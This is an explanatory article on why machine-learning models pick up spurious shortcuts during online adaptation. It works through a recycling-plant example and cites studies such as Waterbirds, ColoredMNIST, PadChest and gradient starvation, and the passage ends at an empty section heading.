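# Shortcut learning during online adaptation under environmental perturbations

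## What is shortcut learning, and what is online adaptation?

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's tendency to solve its training task using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer instead of the feature that determines it. Online adaptation is updating a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on data that arrive while the model is in use. Online adaptation can lead to shortcut learning when a change in the model's environment is irrelevant to the right answer but temporarily coincides with one answer more than another. A model that updates during that time can learn to use the change to predict the answer.

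### An example: the bottle sorter

Suppose a recycling plant sorts bottles with a camera above a conveyor belt. A classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category, marks every bottle as glass or plastic, and an arm pushes it into the matching bin. Further along, a scale weighs the bottle, which determines whether it is glass or plastic. Each night the plant retrains the classifier on the day's pictures, using the scale's results as labels (the answers the model should have given).

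In September the plant hangs a new lamp over the belt. Its light is yellowish and comes on at dusk. Evening lorries bring mostly glass from bars, while daytime lorries bring mostly plastic from households, so for some weeks nearly all the yellow pictures show glass. By December dusk falls in mid-afternoon, and household plastic also passes under the lamp. A classifier that has learned to treat yellow as a sign of glass sends this plastic to the wrong bin. Every label is correct, but the labels don't specify which features of a picture identify the material.

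The thick base and rim of a glass bottle are a *core feature*, a property of the input that determines the correct label even when the surroundings change. The yellow tint is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in some data without determining it, so the link can vanish or reverse. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, here "yellow means glass", that relies on a spurious feature and works only while that link holds. The new lamp is a *label-preserving perturbation*, a change to the input that does not change the correct label. An *environment* is the set of conditions under which inputs arise, such as the lamp, the camera, the season and the mix of lorries. The *adaptation window* is the recent data used for one update or one run of updates, here a single day of data. A plastic bottle under the yellow lamp is a *counterexample*, a correctly labelled input whose spurious feature predicts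 the wrong label.

### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

The standard precursor to the idea of shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early twentieth century by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Von Osten presented Hans as able to do arithmetic and tap out the answers with his hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he used that cue to stop tapping.

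In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term "shortcut learning" to cover the Clever Hans effect and several problems that machine-learning researchers had studied separately. They classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data from the same source, known as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data. A shortcut meets both conditions but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works.

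Their demonstration used a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between shape and position. At least three rules had fitted the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favoured shape. The type of model also mattered. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used the position rule.

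The bottle plant could make the same mistake when testing its model. If it holds back a tenth of each day's pictures to test that night's retraining, those pictures will have the same lighting and lorries as the training pictures, so a model that uses the yellow rule will still pass.

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish several terms used for the problem. A spurious correlation exists in the data when a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task is correlated with the label. A model uses a shortcut, or shows "Clever Hans behaviour", when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. A confounder, in the causal sense, is a common cause that produces the correlation. At the plant, the hour of the day is a confounder because evening brings both the yellow lamp and the lorries from the bars. Some machine-learning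 papers use "confounder" for the spurious feature itself, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

A spurious correlation can also arise without a confounder, either by chance in a small sample or because someone tampered with the data. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds live near water) from those that sampling introduces, such as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection have a photographer's signature.

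### The formal definition

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) uses the tides to show why this definition fits machine learning poorly. Tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable, so a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on the subject that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation holds on unseen data. Other criteria were whether the feature was relevant to the task, whether a human would use it, and whether using it did harm. Many papers mixed these criteria.

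For a model that keeps updating, the criterion of carrying over is the useful one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Write $Y$ for the label, $C$ for the core feature and $S$ for the spurious feature. Then

$$P_{\text{adapt}}(Y \mid C) = P_{\text{later}}(Y \mid C), \qquad P_{\text{adapt}}(Y \mid S) \neq P_{\text{later}}(Y \mid S),$$

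where "adapt" refers to the data in the adaptation window and "later" to the data that the model meets afterwards. If 90% of the bottles under yellow light are glass in October and 30% in December, while a thick base means glass 98% of the time in both months, then the tint is spurious and the base is core.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression problem in which the effect can be calculated exactly. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both inputs puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. The weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, and about 0.05 and 0.95 with $\sigma^2 = 20$. So the best predictor relies almost entirely on $X_2$, and its weights change with the environment. A predictor that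 uses only $X_1$ has a weight of 1 in both environments. It is less accurate in each, but if a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, its error doesn't change, while the other predictor's error becomes enormous.

Definitions differ on whether a spurious correlation can be perfect. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label and that occurs with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues reject definitions of this kind because a correlation can be perfect in a dataset and still be spurious. Their view suits online adaptation better, since a single day's pictures may contain no plastic under the yellow lamp at all, and the tint would still be spurious.

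The definition depends on which later environments one has in mind. Bell and Wang complain that papers rarely specify them, and no rule can carry over to every conceivable environment. If the hours of the lamp and the lorries never changed, "yellow means glass" would keep working. The definition also depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that for someone classifying habitats, the water behind a bird is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction.

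### Forms of online adaptation

In its simplest form an online update moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are, on the current window:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; W_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at time $t$, $W_t$ for the adaptation window, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. A nightly retraining takes many such steps and may mix in older data. A chatbot that reads new examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed is not adapting online in this sense.

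What separates the forms of online adaptation is the source of the learning signal, that is, of whatever goes into $L$.

**Labels that arrive later.** The model predicts first, and the correct answer arrives seconds or months later. The bottle plant works this way, as would a bank that learns after a year which borrowers repaid. The loss compares the prediction with the true label, as in ordinary training.

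**A sequence of labelled tasks.** In continual learning, the model trains on one labelled dataset after another, usually with little or no access to the earlier ones. The plant might train its classifier on bottles, then on jars, then on cans. The sequence can also be one task in changing environments. Researchers in this field mainly worry that new training will overwrite what the model learned before.

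In test-time adaptation, the model updates on the inputs alone, without labels. It may treat its own prediction as the correct label (a *pseudo-label*), or adjust its weights to make its predictions more confident. If the scale broke down, the plant could still adapt its classifier to the new lamp this way, but the classifier's mistakes would then feed into its training.

**Rewards.** In reinforcement learning, the signal is a score for what the model did, and it doesn't specify what the model should have done. The plant might reward the sorting arm based on the price a buyer pays for each bale of plastic. A developer who updates a language model on users' ratings of its replies is also training on rewards.

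### Average and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It seeks the weights with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples available:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The formula contains no term for the spurious feature, and average accuracy, the usual measure of success, doesn't account for it either. To expose a shortcut, researchers divide the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

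Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. For example, a set of 1,000 bottle pictures might contain 450 of glass under yellow light, 450 of plastic under white light, and 50 of each of the opposite combinations. The rule "yellow means glass" gets 900 of them right, so its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

### Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST

Two artificial datasets recur throughout this research, because their makers could set the strength of the spurious link by hand.

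Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from two existing photograph collections. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background, either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl and "landbird" for all other species. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Counterexamples are therefore rare, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so accuracy on the rare groups can be measured.

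Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM, and it reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average is so high because they weighted each group by its share of the training set. A group of 56 images makes up about 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying 40% of such images lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

Arjovsky and colleagues built ColoredMNIST from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each digit red or green so that its colour agrees with the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

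*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces this to two input bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. As a simple case of the formal definition, the digit bit is wrong with probability 0.25 in every environment, while the colour bit's error probability varies between environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM that scored 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, where random guessing would score 50%. A rule based only on colour would score 85% and 10%, so the network had learned something close to that rule. The same kind of network, trained on grey digits, scored 73.0% in the test environment.

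Both datasets were originally used to test ordinary training, where all the data is available at once. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) adapts ColoredMNIST to continual learning by training the model on two coloured environments in sequence, then testing it with the colours inverted.

A quarter of the labels in ColoredMNIST were deliberately flipped to contradict the digit, which makes colour the better predictor during training. The bad labels might therefore partly explain a network's failure on this dataset. In Waterbirds, the labels follow the bird's species without deliberate flips, and the network still misclassified 40% of the test pictures in its worst group.

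## Why do correct labels not prevent a shortcut?

A correct label gives the right answer for an input but doesn't identify the feature that makes it right. Ordinary training compares rules only by their answers, so when the core feature and a shortcut give the same answers on the available data, it has no basis for choosing the core feature. In some windows of data, the shortcut even has the lower loss. Both results follow from the statistics of the data, regardless of how a particular model trains.

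### Rules with equal loss

Let $f$ be the rule "a thick base means glass" and $g$ the rule "yellow means glass". The loss on each picture depends only on the rule's output and the label. If $f(x_i) = g(x_i)$ for all $n$ pictures in the adaptation window, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(g(x_i), y_i).$$

On a day when the plant sorts 500 glass bottles under yellow light and 500 plastic ones under white light, neither rule makes an error. A single plastic bottle under yellow light would give the two rules different losses.

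*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Its examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics show that such predictors can behave very differently after deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from the definition of ERM, which estimates the loss on data from the training distribution and so leaves performance on any other distribution underspecified.

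A cleverer analysis of the same data can't recover the missing information either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example that fits coloured digits whose shape matches a binary label in 75% of cases and whose colour matches it in 85%. Two different processes could have produced these figures:

- The label follows the shape and colour is spurious, as in ColoredMNIST's two training environments.
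- The label follows the colour, with 15% noise. Shape is spurious, and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another.

If the two environments are pooled in equal parts, each combination of shape, colour and label occurs as often under one process as under the other. No algorithm can then determine from the pooled inputs and labels alone which process produced them. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for data from a broad class of processes, some other process with different core features would generate the same data.

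An ordinary network trained on ColoredMNIST scored 14.5% on the test set. The same kind of network scored 80.1% when trained on a mirrored dataset, where the label follows the colour. Both relied mainly on colour, which was wrong for ColoredMNIST and correct for the mirrored dataset. A method that tries to infer the environments from the data scored 67.2% on ColoredMNIST and 17.8% on the mirrored dataset.

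### The condition for harm

A label-preserving perturbation can become a shortcut only if it carries information about the label within the adaptation window. If the new lamp had lit the same proportion of glass bottles as of plastic bottles, the tint would have been independent of the material, $P_{\text{adapt}}(Y \mid S) = P_{\text{adapt}}(Y)$, and a rule based on the tint would have done no better than guessing.

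Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, prove that such a perturbation is harmless if it is independent of the label and two assumptions hold. The label must affect the input only through the core feature, and the core feature must be fully recoverable from the input. The predictor with the lowest possible expected loss then uses only the core feature, and its expected loss stays the same if the perturbation later becomes linked to the label.

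In practice, an independent perturbation can even help. A classifier that sees both materials under both lamps has to recognise a thick base in either light, much as it would with *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of training inputs with their labels unchanged. If the yellow light made the edge of the base hard to see, Makar and colleagues' assumption about recovering the core feature would fail. The lamp would then add noise and reduce accuracy somewhat, but the rule "yellow means glass" would still be useless.

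The lamp and the material have to be independent within the window itself. If a window contains only five yellow pictures and the two materials are equally common, all five show the same material with probability 1/16, even when lamp and material are unrelated.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use a stricter condition, which identifies when a spurious feature improves on the core feature. With $C$ for the core feature and $S$ for the spurious one, it is

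$$P_{\text{adapt}}(Y \mid C, S) \neq P_{\text{adapt}}(Y \mid C), \qquad P_{\text{later}}(Y \mid C, S) = P_{\text{later}}(Y \mid C).$$

If the shortcut feature $S$ provides information about the label that the core feature $C$ lacks during adaptation, but provides none later, the best possible predictor for the adaptation window uses $S$. If $S$ is informative but only repeats what $C$ already provides, a model can learn the shortcut but doesn't need it to reach the lowest loss. Which case applies depends on how much $C$ reveals about the label.

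### When the core feature is fully predictive

Many datasets have a core feature that completely determines the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) argues that most hand-labelled datasets have one, because someone who labels a digit looks at its shape and ignores its colour.

Correct labels offer some protection if the window contains counterexamples, because "yellow means glass" gets them wrong and the core rule gets them right. Without counterexamples, the two rules have the same error. The Waterbirds training set did contain counterexamples, but the network still did badly on its worst group. Equal error therefore can't fully explain shortcuts, and the course of training also matters.

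Counterexamples also leave room for rules that use both features. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, a core input $x_c$ (0 or 1) always equals the label, and a spurious input $x_s$ (also 0 or 1) usually does. A linear classifier answers 1 when

$$w_c x_c + w_s x_s \geq \tfrac{1}{2}(w_c + w_s).$$

Every classifier with $w_c > |w_s|$ makes no errors on these data. For example, a classifier with $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0.5$ has a threshold of 0.75 and is right on all four combinations of inputs, including the counterexamples. But if a stronger lamp raises $x_s$ to 2, an input with $x_c = 0$ scores 1, and the classifier wrongly answers 1. Only a classifier with $w_s = 0$ stays correct however much $x_s$ changes. Adding training environments that vary how often $x_s$ matches the label doesn't help, because all these classifiers still make no errors.

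The same ambiguity affects the core features. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the core features in the training data are bounded and leave a gap around the true boundary between the classes, every deterministic algorithm fails in some possible environment. Several boundaries fit through the gap, and nothing in the data identifies the true one.

### When the core feature is noisy

Dirt or a bad camera angle can make a thick base look thin. The scale still weighs the bottle correctly, so the label is right, but the base's appearance no longer always matches the label. The shortcut can then have a lower loss than the core rule.

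Write the label, the core feature $c$ and the spurious feature $s$ as $+1$ for glass and $-1$ for plastic. Suppose that the materials are equally common, that $c$ matches the label in 90% of cases and $s$ in 95%, and that the two features err independently given the label. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of glass (the natural logarithm of the probability of glass divided by that of plastic) are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{glass} \mid c, s)}{P(\text{plastic} \mid c, s)} = c\,\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} + s\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.20\,c + 2.94\,s.$$

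The best prediction is glass when this sum is positive. Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the sum always has the same sign as $s$, so the model always follows the spurious feature. The core feature changes only the model's confidence. The odds are 171 to 1 in favour of the shared answer when the features agree, and 19 to 9 in favour of the spurious feature's answer when they disagree.

| How often $s$ matches the label | Accuracy of the optimal rule from the window | Accuracy using $c$ alone |
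|---|---|---|
| 95% (adaptation window) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% ($s$ is random) | 50% | 90% |
| 5% (the link has reversed) | 5% | 90% |

The logistic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer) averages about 0.33 in the window for the best rule that uses $c$ alone and 0.12 for the rule that uses both features. Even a model that minimises its loss perfectly will therefore learn the shortcut.

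If $s$ matched the label in 91% of cases, a small advantage over $c$, the optimal rule would still follow $s$ every time. At 85%, the weight of $s$ would drop to 1.73 and the rule would follow $c$. But two spurious features that each matched the label in 85% of cases, again with independent errors, would outweigh $c$ by 3.47 to 2.20 whenever they agreed.

Whether the core feature is noisy depends partly on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast labels that people assign by looking at the input with labels from another source, such as a biopsy result when the input is an X-ray. When several annotators label the same picture, the label can be almost a fixed function of the picture. A biopsy may reveal something that the X-ray shows poorly or not at all. Labels that arrive after deployment, such as the plant's weights and a bank's repayment records, often come from a source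 other than the input, so noisy core features are probably common in online adaptation.

Human labels may not prevent a shortcut either. Ahuja and colleagues point out that people who label a blurred object may rely on its background, in which case this spurious feature influences the label itself.

### When the core feature is hidden

Sometimes the input doesn't show the core feature, for example when one bottle lies behind another. The term with $c$ then drops out of the log-odds, leaving $2.94\,s$. In the window, a model that uses the tint reaches 95% accuracy on these inputs, compared with 50% for guessing without it.

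A few pictures in which the core feature is hidden can make a shortcut worthwhile, even if that feature is otherwise perfect. Suppose the base is visible and decisive in 80% of pictures and hidden in the rest. A model that uses the base when it is visible and guesses otherwise is right 90% of the time. If it uses the tint instead of guessing, it is right 99% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 81% if the link between tint and material later reverses.

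In an extreme case from medicine, Hill and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the network was moderately accurate. Nothing in a knee determines whether someone eats beans, so the network must have used features that happened to correlate with diet in that dataset.

*Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. The networks could use parts of the images that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The evidence was strong for chest X-rays. For glaucoma, in photographs of the back of the eye, performance showed no sign of a shortcut, though a model can also use the wrong feature within the right region.

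### The PadChest experiment

*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) created a shortcut with real images and unaltered labels. It used 433 chest X-rays from the public collection PadChest: 218 showed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and 215 were normal. Some were anteroposterior (AP) views, in which the X-ray beam enters through the chest, and others were posteroanterior (PA) views, in which it enters through the back.

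For training and validation, they selected images so that every diseased heart appeared in an AP view and every normal one in a PA view. They didn't edit any pixels or change any labels. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, on 275 of the X-rays. It reached 100% accuracy on those images and 97.9% on the 48 validation images.

The test set also included images that broke the link:

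| Test images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, AP view | 29 | 100.0% |
| Normal, PA view | 28 | 96.4% |
| Enlarged heart, PA view | 25 | 40.0% |
| Normal, AP view | 28 | 39.3% |

The network's accuracy was 98.2% on the images that preserved the link between view and label, and 39.6% on the 53 that broke it. A rule based only on the view would have scored zero on those 53, so the network had probably also learned something about the heart, but not enough to outweigh the view on most of them.

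The experiment is artificial because Zhang and colleagues created the perfect link by selecting images. They say that the selected images don't represent the PadChest population, and they present the result only as a motivating example. They also trained the network on a fixed dataset, not a stream of new cases. The sample of 53 images is small, so a 95% confidence interval for the 39.6% runs from roughly 27% to 53%.

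Unlike the tint of a lamp, the view also affects how the heart itself appears, making it look larger in an AP image because it lies further from the detector. A model that judged only the heart's apparent size would therefore also make more mistakes on normal AP images and diseased PA ones. A radiologist quoted in *Mask of Truth* said the diagnosis for one chest X-ray would depend heavily on which of the two views it was. Zhang and colleagues do not report training a comparison network on a balanced mix of views, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the selection. Their experiment does show that a model with correct training labels and high validation accuracy can perform very poorly once the link between view and disease breaks.

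### Would more data fix it?

More data from the same window only gives a more precise estimate of the same association. In the 90%/95% example, an estimate of how often $s$ matches the label has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and 0.07 with 100,000. Both estimates centre on 95%, so the optimal rule stays the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical fire detector whose training photographs of fires were mostly taken after the fire engines arrived. It might treat the engines as a sign of fire and miss a fire that has just started, and more photographs of the same kind would not correct this.

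Tanaka and colleagues tested this in a setting where they could verify that the perturbation preserved the right answer. Their models use 59 numerical features of a mathematical problem to predict how likely one optimisation algorithm is to beat another on it. In their main test, both algorithms search using only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values without changing their order doesn't affect the result, but it does change 23 of the features. A model with all 59 features had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. A model with only the 36 unaffected features scored 0.45 on both.

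They then doubled the training set of 2,400 problems in two ways and tested the results on four other types of stretching. Adding 2,400 new ordinary problems left the average $R^2$ at 0.23, compared with 0.25 before, while adding a stretched copy of each existing problem raised it to 0.58. On ordinary test problems, the copies lowered $R^2$ from 0.85 to 0.75 and the new ordinary problems gave the best result, so someone who looked only at that test would have chosen the data that left the shortcut in place.

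Extra ordinary data did help once the inputs no longer contained the spurious information. When the features used only the rank of each value, which stretching can't change, adding new ordinary problems raised $R^2$ on stretched problems from 0.66 to 0.74.

Data from other conditions can change the optimal rule. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the pooled data comes from an environment where $s$ is random. The spurious feature then matches the label in a fraction $0.95 - 0.45q$ of cases. Once $q$ exceeds one ninth, this falls below the core feature's 90%, and the best rule follows $c$. If the link is reversed in the added environment, the threshold drops to one eighteenth. Deliberately collecting counterexamples has a similar effect, and Zhang and colleagues used them to weaken a shortcut in a separate experiment on small photographs.

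Recording where each example came from also helps. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise the common practice of shuffling together data from different sources, because it destroys the evidence of which associations vary. If 80% of cow pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% from another do, the difference suggests that the background is spurious, but the pooled data show only an average. The two processes in Lin and colleagues' example can likewise be distinguished once the environments are separate. A method that used this information scored 66.4% when shape was the core feature and 84.7% when colour was. Lin and colleagues suggest that easily collected information, such as the time or location of each example, can sometimes replace explicit environment labels.

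Varied training data helps only if it weakens the link between the label and the irrelevant information. Tanaka and colleagues warn that even a diverse set of training problems may preserve that link. The bottle plant could add pictures from ten other plants, with different cameras and brands of bottle, and its model could still learn the same shortcut if all of the plants switched on a yellow lamp at dusk, just as the glass arrived from the bars.

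## Why does training favour the perturbation over the real feature?

Training lowers the loss in small steps. A feature that lowers it quickly gains weight before a slower one has had much effect, so the model can rely more on a spurious feature early in training, even when the core feature alone predicts every label. How long this lasts depends on the share of counterexamples, the length of training and what else the input contains.

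When the core feature alone gives the lowest possible error, the statistics of the data don't explain why a model learns a shortcut. The Waterbirds dataset comes close to this case.

### A regression with two features

In the bottle example, let $c$ be $+1$ for a thick base and $-1$ for a thin one. The label $y$ ($+1$ for glass, $-1$ for plastic) always equals $c$. The tint $s$ is $+1$ for yellow and $-1$ for white, and it matches the label in 95% of cases. Because the lamp colours the whole picture, suppose the tint enters the input three times as strongly as the base, so the input is $(c, 3s)$.

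A logistic regression gives these inputs the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, both starting at zero, and answers "glass" when its output is positive. Write $a = w_c$ for the core feature's contribution to the output and $b = 3w_s$ for the shortcut's. The *margin* of an example is the output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the model is confident. It equals $a + b$ when the two features agree and $a - b$ on a counterexample. The average loss is

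$$L = 0.95\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(a+b)}\right) + 0.05\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(a-b)}\right).$$

With very small steps, and with $t$ for the step size times the number of steps, gradient descent changes the contributions at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 0.95\,\sigma(-a-b) + 0.05\,\sigma(b-a), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 9\left[0.95\,\sigma(-a-b) - 0.05\,\sigma(b-a)\right],$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The 9 appears because the factor of 3 counts twice. It makes the gradient for $w_s$ three times as large, and it makes each unit of $w_s$ move the output three times as far.

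At the start, $a$ and $b$ are zero and every $\sigma$ is one half. The core feature's contribution then grows at a rate of 0.5 and the shortcut's at $9 \times 0.45 = 4.05$, which is 8.1 times as fast. For a general scale $k$ and match rate $p$, the ratio of the shortcut's rate to the core feature's is $k^2(2p-1)$. At a match rate of 95%, the shortcut's contribution grows faster when its scale exceeds about 1.05. In a window without counterexamples, any scale above 1 is enough.

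The terms $\sigma(-a-b)$ and $\sigma(b-a)$ also determine how much each example contributes to later steps. An example's weight in the gradient is $\sigma$ of minus its margin, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right answer. With steps of size 0.01, training goes as follows:

| Steps | Shortcut's contribution $b$ | Core feature's contribution $a$ | Margin on counterexamples |
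|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| 2,300 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

By step 500, the weight of each example on which the features agree has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. These examples make up 95% of the data, and the model already classifies them correctly, mostly because of the tint. The core feature's contribution now grows at about a sixth of its initial rate, and half of that growth comes from the 5% of the data that are counterexamples. The model misclassifies all the counterexamples until about step 2,300. Without the tint in the input, it would have classified every example correctly after one step.

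If training continues, $a$ keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while $b$ settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 1.47$. The core feature eventually determines the model's answer, but the shortcut's weight never returns to zero. An adaptation run of a few hundred steps would end while the model still followed the shortcut whenever the two features disagreed.

### Simplicity bias

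The tint's larger scale is an assumption of the example. Some researchers who work on shortcuts study which features have such an advantage in real networks.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) attributes this preference to simplicity. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. One piece is enough if all high values mean glass and all low values mean plastic, but a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

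A network with one hidden layer can provably ignore a complex feature altogether. In the setting of the proof, one feature separates the classes with a single cut, while another separates them into three alternating bands. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. After training, the weights on the simple feature are large, while those on the banded feature have hardly moved from their random starting values.

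Experiments with images gave the same result. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change their answers. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

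The preference can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, a network could reach only 95% accuracy using the simple feature, but 100% using any one of several complex features. The networks relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and scored 100%.

Applying these results to real shortcuts requires assuming that spurious features are usually simpler than core features, as Shah and colleagues hypothesise. It's plausible that a tint is simpler than a bottle's shape, but the assumption is less obvious for two features of similar complexity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that work of this kind had no general definition of a "feature" and so relied on partly artificial datasets, where the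 features are easy to name.

The base and the tint in the regression are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, since each needs one cut. Their difference in scale is closer to what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls *availability*. The paper varies availability separately from how well a feature predicts the label, and its experiments and theory both show that higher availability can outweigh better prediction. In the theory, this bias is inevitable for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs) but not for a linear model. The regression shows that a linear model can still favour a shortcut for part of its training.

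Availability also depends on the data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. Light from a new lamp that shines almost only on glass would therefore be both more predictive of the label and more available than light from one that shines on somewhat more glass than plastic.

### Gradient starvation

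Simplicity may explain which feature a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the other one later. The shrinking weights in the regression suggest a reason. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for a version of this effect, in which frequent features take away the gradient the network needs to learn rare ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a theorem. They describe each feature $j$ by its strength $s_j^2$ in the training data and by the network's final response to it, $z_j^*$. If two features are coupled, meaning that examples contain some of both, and feature 1 is the stronger, then

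$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0.$$

Making the strong feature stronger makes the trained network respond less to the weak one, even though the weak feature is as informative as before. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights (the neural tangent kernel regime). It also assumes two classes, two coupled features and the cross-entropy loss, which is called the logistic loss when there are two classes.

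In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues arranged points in a plane so that the two classes formed interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight vertical line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation didn't restore the curved boundary.

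Pezeshki and colleagues used ColoredMNIST to test whether networks fail because they learn the colour or because they don't learn the digit's shape. They compared ordinary training with training that penalises large outputs, which their theory predicts should stop one feature from starving another. When they showed both networks blank images with only the reversed colour, each scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. With the digits restored, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the penalised one 67.2%, because the penalised network had also learned the shape, which usually outweighed colour. This supports starvation as a cause, although they used the test environment to choose the strength of the penalty, and the dataset's flipped labels make shape an imperfect core feature.

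Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful. If the strongest features in training stay reliable after deployment, ignoring the weaker ones helps a network avoid fitting noise.

### Geometric and statistical skews

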